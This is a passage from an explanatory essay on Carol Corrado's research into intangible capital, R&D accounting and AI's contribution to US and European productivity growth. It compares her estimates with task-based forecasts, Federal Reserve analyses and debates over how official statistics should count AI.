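In the appendix to *Intangible Capital and Modern Economies* (2022), Corrado, Haskel and colleagues take spending on purchased intangibles from the national accounts and count a fixed share of it as investment: 80 percent for management consulting, 60 percent for advertising and market research, and 50 percent for design. To measure the intangibles that companies produce themselves, they start with wages. For Europe, they assume that marketing managers spend 15 percent of their time building brands and that other marketing professionals spend 50 percent. If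 an industry pays each group €1 million, €650,000 of those wages goes to brand building. They multiply this by 1.8 to cover other costs, which gives about €1.2 million of investment.

The group's estimates still rest on assumptions, but using the same ones everywhere makes countries easier to compare. The estimates generally show American businesses investing a larger share of output in intangibles than European ones, with northern Europe closer to the American level than southern Europe. Comparisons of training need more caution because the European figures draw on surveys from 2005, 2010 and 2015, while the American ones extrapolate from a single government survey in 1995.

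Corrado, Haskel and Jona-Lasinio also used the international data to look for spillovers, which are benefits to businesses other than the one that paid. If one company copies another's way of managing stock, its output rises without any investment of its own, and growth accounting assigns the gain to TFP. Their study, published in the *Oxford Bulletin of Economics and Statistics* in 2017, covered ten EU countries from 1998 to 2007. It found that intangibles other than R&D raised output by more than their share of income would predict, which is consistent with spillovers. But if Prescott was right that the spending estimates are too low, the income share is also too low, and the gap could partly be measurement error.

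In their 2022 paper, Corrado and colleagues asked why productivity growth in the United States and Europe had slowed since the financial crisis when intangible capital was still growing relatively fast. In later growth accounts, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2024) found that the contribution of intangible capital deepening held up after the crisis, except in Japan, where it slowed after 2013. The slowdown elsewhere must therefore have come mainly from other parts of the growth equation, such as tangible investment or TFP. Weaker spillovers from intangibles are one possible cause, since they would reduce TFP growth without reducing the measured contribution of capital. Many other things would have the same effect, and they can't be told apart in TFP growth because it is measured as a residual.

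### What the official accounts adopted

The BEA began to count R&D as investment in 2013, along with the cost of creating films, books and other entertainment originals. *The Evolving Treatment of R&D in the U.S. National Economic Accounts* (Moylan and Okubo, 2020) puts R&D investment at $570 billion in 2017, or 2.9 percent of GDP. The change did not add all of that to GDP, because government research was already counted as public consumption. Reclassifying it added only the depreciation on the new capital.

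The accounts still leave out most of the third group, including brands, training and organizational improvements. They also leave out some designs and the development of new financial products. By the 2009 paper's estimates, these omitted assets contribute more to growth than R&D does. Intangible capital added 0.84 percentage points a year to productivity growth from 1995 to 2003, of which scientific R&D supplied 0.08 and training and organization 0.27.

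Corrado thinks the 2002 conference helped bring about the change in how the BEA treats R&D. At the Federal Reserve's centennial event, she recalled that when the organizers asked for papers, Barbara Fraumeni of the BEA "jumped up" and told Landefeld that she wanted to write one on treating R&D as investment. The BEA adopted the idea ten years later, and Corrado called the conference "rather consequential".

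Fraumeni presented *R&D in the National Income and Product Accounts*, a paper she wrote with her colleague Sumiye Okubo. It estimated that returns to R&D capital accounted for 10 percent of US economic growth from 1961 to 2000, and that counting R&D as investment would raise the national saving rate from 19 to 21 percent.

But the BEA had begun reconsidering its treatment of R&D in 1992 and published its first R&D satellite account in 1994. Fraumeni and Okubo had written about the subject in 2000 and presented a paper on the returns to R&D in January 2001, more than a year before the conference. The National Science Foundation later paid for a fuller satellite account, published in 2006, and the international standard for national accounts included the change in 2008. In *R&D and Productivity Growth* (2007), Sveikauskas credited the progress up to then to the BEA's economists and the Canberra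 II Group, an international group of experts on measuring capital.

Moylan and Okubo treat the 2002 paper as one step in this sequence and mention the conference only in a footnote. Okubo, who co-wrote that paper, was well placed to give the conference more credit if she thought it deserved it. The conference probably brought the BEA's work to a wider audience and may have sped that work up, but R&D would very likely have entered the accounts anyway.

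## Data, AI and productivity growth

Much of what businesses spend on AI goes into software and databases, assets that Corrado had been trying to measure since 2002. In *Artificial intelligence and productivity* (2021), Corrado, Haskel and Jona-Lasinio asked whether the part of this spending that national accounts miss could explain why productivity growth had slowed while AI was improving quickly.

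Corrado and her coauthors treated AI as a mix of hardware, software and databases. Facial recognition, for example, improved because faster computers ran better software on larger collections of images. The national accounts already counted computers and software as investment, but missed much of the spending on databases.

They tested an explanation called the *J-curve*, proposed by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson. Suppose a retailer moves ten of its 100 sales staff to building a customer database. Sales fall by a tenth, and so does measured productivity, because nobody counts the database as output. Later the ten go back to selling, and the database helps everyone sell more. Measured productivity jumps, and growth accounting attributes the increase to TFP because nobody counts the database as capital either. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs in the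 shape of a J.

Corrado and colleagues calculated how much uncounted intangibles had distorted measured total factor productivity (TFP) growth in the United States and ten European countries, using data from 1995 to 2017. In Europe the error was at most about 0.2 percentage points a year and had no particular trend. The US error slightly resembled a J-curve, with measured TFP growth going from almost 0.4 points too high in the mid-2000s to about 0.2 points too low in 2011, before the error began to reverse. The understatement was too small and brief to explain the long slowdown after the financial crisis.

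The dip was short because intangibles lose value quickly. The authors assumed that software and databases lose almost a third of their value each year. Such assets must earn back their cost quickly, so their uncounted benefits soon offset the uncounted spending. The authors acknowledged that AI investments might last longer, or that it might be too early to see their effect.

### Data as an asset

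Under the 2008 international accounting rules, countries count database software and the cost of putting data into a database as investment, but not the data themselves. A 2025 revision recommends treating data as an asset.

In *Data, Intangible Capital, and Productivity*, Corrado, Haskel and colleagues (2024) measured how much industries in nine European countries invested in data, and concluded that about half of intangible capital is essentially data capital. Corrado's earlier totals already included most of this capital. For example, if a retailer builds a marketing strategy from its customer records, her framework counts the spending as marketing.

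Corrado and her coauthors found that data both raise and lower productivity. Businesses get more output from data capital than from other capital, which adds about 0.2 percentage points to annual labor productivity growth. Official statistics don't show this gain.

The other effect comes from secrecy, since companies can't copy the purchase records on a rival's servers. As more know-how depends on private data, less of it spills over to other businesses, and TFP grows more slowly. Corrado and her co-authors think this may have taken as much as 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points a year off recent TFP growth. Slower TFP growth also lowers labor productivity growth, so the loss could be larger than the gain.

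### Innovation in the method of innovation

A *general-purpose technology*, such as steam power or electricity, is one that many industries use, that keeps improving and that prompts further innovation. An *innovation in the method of innovation* makes innovation itself more productive. The economist Zvi Griliches gave the example of hybrid corn, a method of breeding better corn for each locality, not a single better variety.

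Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, treat modern AI as both a technology with uses across the economy and one that speeds up invention, as several other economists had suggested. Steam engines were widely used but did little to speed up invention, while hybrid corn advanced invention only within farming. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, a paper on the San Francisco Fed's website, also reports "suggestive evidence" that generative AI is both kinds of technology.

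In the group's model, an upstream sector makes commercial knowledge and a downstream sector uses it to produce everything else. The upstream sector includes software companies and the research, design and marketing departments inside other businesses. An upstream team might write facial recognition software that an airport security company then uses. AI can make the software team more productive and give the security company better tools.

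Bontadini and colleagues call these the production effect and the use effect. For software, they add up as follows:

contribution to labor productivity growth = (software industries' share of output × their TFP growth) + (software capital's share of income × growth in software capital per hour worked)

The first term is the production effect and the second is the use effect. Software capital here includes software R&D, even by firms outside the software industry, such as carmakers, because most of the cost of training AI models is recorded as software R&D.

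Earlier technologies took so long to affect growth noticeably because their shares of the economy were small. From 1760 to 1800, steam engine production was about 0.2 percent of the British economy, and income from steam engines was 0.1 percent. TFP in the industry grew 3 percent a year and the stock of steam engines 4 percent. Steam therefore added 0.002 × 3 + 0.001 × 4, or 0.01 percentage points a year, to growth. US software industries already make up about 6 percent of the nonfarm business economy, so similar growth rates have a much larger effect.

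### What the US figures show

Bontadini and colleagues applied the formula to official US productivity data, which they supplemented with surveys of business R&D. The figures below are annual averages for nonfarm businesses:

| | 2012–2017 | 2017–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Labor productivity growth | 0.8% | 2.0% |
| TFP growth, all industries | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| TFP growth, software industries | 2.5% | 5.6% |
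| Software's contribution to labor productivity growth | 0.4 points | 1.0 point |

Software and software R&D contributed half of the 2.0 percent growth in the later period and half of the 1.2-point increase between the periods. In the later period, the production effect contributed 0.37 points and the use effect 0.67 points. The paper's text gives the 0.37 figure for 2012–2017, but it fits only the later period. About a third of the use effect came from software companies' use of their own software.

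In the slides for their January 2026 talk, Corrado and colleagues credited AI with the whole percentage point, and noted that computers and communications technology had contributed more at their peak. They also said that AI was "not a bubble". They were referring to AI's effect on productivity, and that effect doesn't settle whether AI companies are worth their share prices.

One slide shows that finance, retail and manufacturing all pulled TFP growth down between 2018 and 2023, even though they were among the six industries that led in adopting AI software. Their spending on software could still have raised labor productivity through the use effect, but these figures show no sign of a wider efficiency gain.

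### The long-run estimates

The group also estimated how much AI could add to growth in the long run. When TFP grows faster upstream, knowledge gets cheaper compared with other products, so businesses invest in more of it. The total effect is:

extra labor productivity growth = (share × advantage) + (share ÷ labor's share of income × advantage)

Here "share" is the upstream sector's share of output, which the authors assume equals intangible capital's share of income. "Advantage" is the extra upstream TFP growth from AI. The authors set labor's share at 60 percent.

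For the United States, they used a share of 15 percent and an advantage of 2.5 points, which gives 0.15 × 2.5 + (0.15 ÷ 0.6) × 2.5, or 1 percentage point a year. For Europe, they used 10 percent and 1 point, which gives just under 0.3 of a point.

The US share is plausible. Intangible investment is already about 18 percent of output in the market sector, and the authors used a lower figure in case AI cuts costs faster than demand grows. The 2.5-point advantage is harder to defend. TFP growth in software industries exceeded the average for all nonfarm businesses by 2.1 points a year from 2012 to 2017 and by 4.7 points from 2017 to 2024. The authors attributed the whole increase to generative AI and then applied it to all intangibles, including brands, design and training.

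Their reason is that businesses already use AI in marketing and product development, and that the data AI needs are widespread. In a survey of about 400 British firms, investment in data was about 10 percent of market-sector output, compared with 4 percent for software. They also point out that prices of intangibles fell by 2.5 points a year relative to business output between 2019 and 2022. But that decline measures the whole productivity advantage, not the part that AI added, and the period ends in the year ChatGPT came out. If only software gets the boost, with a share of 5 percent, their table gives a US gain of 0.33 points.

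The model also does not specify how long the economy takes to reach the higher growth rate. A country that imported all its software and other upstream products would lose the production effect, about 40 percent of the total.

The European figure is lower because software has contributed less to productivity growth there. From 2015 to 2019, it added about 0.2 percentage points a year in ten EU countries, compared with 0.47 in the United States. The gap arose mainly because TFP in Europe's software industries barely grew and European businesses added software more slowly. Corrado does not appear to have written about AI safety. The only comment on regulation in her main AI papers is that Europe was already behind before GDPR, its data protection law, so such rules cannot fully explain the gap.

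### Why task-based estimates are lower

For most other forecasts, economists estimate what fraction of work tasks AI could help with, how many of those would be profitable to automate, and how much money that would save. Bontadini and colleagues give a simplified example from OECD research. If AI could affect 30 percent of tasks, businesses automate 20 percent of those, and automation cuts the cost of each by 30 percent, the saving is 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 1.8 percent. Spread over ten years, that is 0.18 percentage points a year.

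Daron Acemoglu of MIT estimated a still smaller effect, with AI adding 0.064 points a year to TFP growth, or 0.12 points to labor productivity growth once businesses had invested in response. Corrado's US estimate is about eight times as high. Most of the gap exists before counting any extra investment, since her production effect alone is 0.38 points, six times Acemoglu's TFP gain.

The estimates differ partly because Acemoglu assumed AI could affect only about 20 percent of tasks. The larger reason is that a task-based estimate measures a one-time saving, so growth returns to its old rate once businesses have automated the tasks. In Corrado's model, AI makes the upstream sector improve faster every year, so the boost continues.

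Acemoglu explicitly left out the possibility that AI changes the process of science. Corrado's group also leaves out scientific breakthroughs, but includes cheaper commercial innovation, such as new software and product designs.

The case for a lasting boost is stronger now than when Acemoglu made his estimate, because AI models can complete much longer software tasks and help with AI research. Similar progress in marketing or staff training is much less certain.

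### Is all software AI?

The main weakness of the US result is that it counts all software as AI. Payroll programs and online shops raise productivity too, and companies would have kept improving them without machine learning. The Marginal Revolution blogger who discussed the paper in *AI is everywhere but in the productivity statistics…* (2025) was "not quite sure what they (or anyone, for that matter) mean by AI".

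Software was already adding 0.4 points a year in 2012–2017. If it would have kept adding that much without AI, then AI contributed at most 0.6 points. AI's contribution would be smaller if other changes, such as cloud computing or the shift to remote work in the pandemic, caused some of the acceleration, as they could have.

The dates are also a problem. The authors start their later period in 2017 because that year Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. But ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022, so most of the period came before businesses could easily use generative AI. Highfill and Samuels, whose study BEA's *Research Spotlight* describes, look for AI's effects from 2022 instead.

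The R&D surveys give a rough idea of how much the definition matters. In 2022, US companies spent about $33 billion of their own money on AI R&D and eight times as much on software R&D. Software R&D supplied about half of the use effect, or 0.33 points a year. If AI was responsible for only an eighth of that, its contribution was about 0.04 points. This estimate leaves out AI in finished software, and companies may classify AI projects inconsistently, but the gap between 0.04 and 0.33 points is very large.

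Corrado has several reasons for using software anyway. Companies add AI to products they already sell, such as Google Search and Microsoft Office, so it cannot be cleanly separated from other software. Task-based studies also depend on software, since many of the tasks they count would need new programs built on a language model. Economists have used the same production-and-use method for steam, electricity and computers.

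These are good reasons to start with software, but they don't show how much of its contribution came from AI. Corrado and her coauthors conceded in the working paper that a definitive answer would need further research. They were less cautious in the abstract of the short published version, *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026), where they wrote that AI was "already materially affecting" official productivity measures.

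### The Federal Reserve staff's assessment

In 1996, Corrado and Slifman asked whether official statistics were missing a rise in productivity. The recent rise does appear in official statistics, but economists disagree about its cause.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (November 2026), Carollo, Crane and two colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board reached a different conclusion from Corrado's. They found that AI's effect on overall productivity growth appeared small so far, and that the recent pickup probably reflected factors that predated the spread of generative AI. They still expect large and lasting effects eventually.

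The two results could both be right because Carollo and colleagues focus on generative AI, while Corrado's group counts all software, including the older machine learning that companies used before ChatGPT. Software could have supplied half of productivity growth since 2017 even if generative AI supplied very little.

Still, the staff paper gives reason for caution about Corrado's long-run estimate. Businesses' use of AI in R&D remains relatively low, according to a Chinese summary of the paper, 金融界's *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026). Researchers have to adopt AI as a method of innovation before it can speed up their work.

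Other recent figures are mixed. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) shows that productivity in the information sector, which includes software publishers, has grown much faster than in the whole economy since generative AI arrived. That fits Corrado's production effect. But in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter*, Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) found that a few industries accounted for most of the national pickup in productivity growth and that differences in AI adoption explained little of it.

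International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026) cites San Francisco Fed figures as evidence that AI may not be the main cause of faster productivity growth. Output per hour grew 2.5 percent a year from early 2023 to mid-2026, and 1.3 points of that came from investment and from using labor and equipment more intensively. But Corrado's accounts include some investment in AI's contribution. Nearly two-thirds of the contribution she measures comes from businesses using more software capital, and the San Francisco investment figures could include some of that software.

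A figure from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, is harder to reconcile with Corrado's findings. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reports that TFP grew only 0.07 percent in the year to early 2026, after adjusting for how intensively businesses used their workers and equipment. If software industries were still adding 0.37 points, TFP in the rest of the economy must have fallen. However, one year of TFP data is very noisy, and her figures stop in 2024.

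Syverson (2026), one of the economists who developed the J-curve, thinks it is too early to be certain whether AI is affecting productivity across the economy. That seems right for generative AI, but Corrado's evidence that software has become a major source of US growth is much stronger.

### How statistics should count AI

Corrado set out what she wants from official statistics in a September 2025 review of *Making AI Count*, a paper by John Lourenze Poquiz and Diane Coyle, whose team had shared the Indigo Prize with hers. Coyle and Poquiz (2025) argue that official figures will capture AI's value poorly because definitions and surveys change slowly.

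In *Review of “Making AI Count”*, Corrado (2025) agreed about the delays, which had affected her own research. The US industry classification dates from 1997 and still groups software publishers with publishers of newspapers, books and magazines. She called this "outdated and unjustified". As a result, her figures for software industries include some print media.

She was also unimpressed by the main official remedy, the 2025 international standard's recommendation to list AI software as a separate category. She thought fast-changing products had already made the category "next to useless". For example, statisticians would have to decide whether Microsoft Office became AI software when Microsoft added its Copilot assistant.

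Corrado would rather treat many such features as quality improvements, which hedonic price indexes might be able to measure. Microsoft charged $70 a year for a personal Office subscription and in 2025 began charging another $30 for AI features. If statisticians treat the increase as inflation, the price has risen 43 percent with no gain in output. If the features are worth $30, the quality-adjusted price hasn't changed and real output per subscription has risen 43 percent.

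She also asked for statistics by *business function*, meaning activities common to every industry, such as R&D, marketing and transport. If a carmaker uses AI to design vehicles and a bank uses it to write advertisements, industry statistics record only that a carmaker and a bank use AI. Statistics by function would show whether businesses were using AI in product design, which matters a great deal if AI mainly affects innovation.

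The sharpest disagreement was over total factor productivity (TFP). Coyle and Poquiz found it unhelpful because it doesn't reveal how AI makes a business more efficient. Corrado replied that TFP would still capture the cost savings, as it had for earlier technologies, and that economists need it as a baseline when looking for spillovers. She's right that it should capture many of the savings, but because TFP is a residual, it can't show that AI caused them.

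In the October version of their paper, Coyle and Poquiz thank Corrado for her comments and accept that economists can infer AI's overall effect from software investment, software R&D or TFP. They still want statistical agencies to collect data on which AI services businesses buy. Those data would help show how much of the contribution Corrado attributes to software comes from AI.
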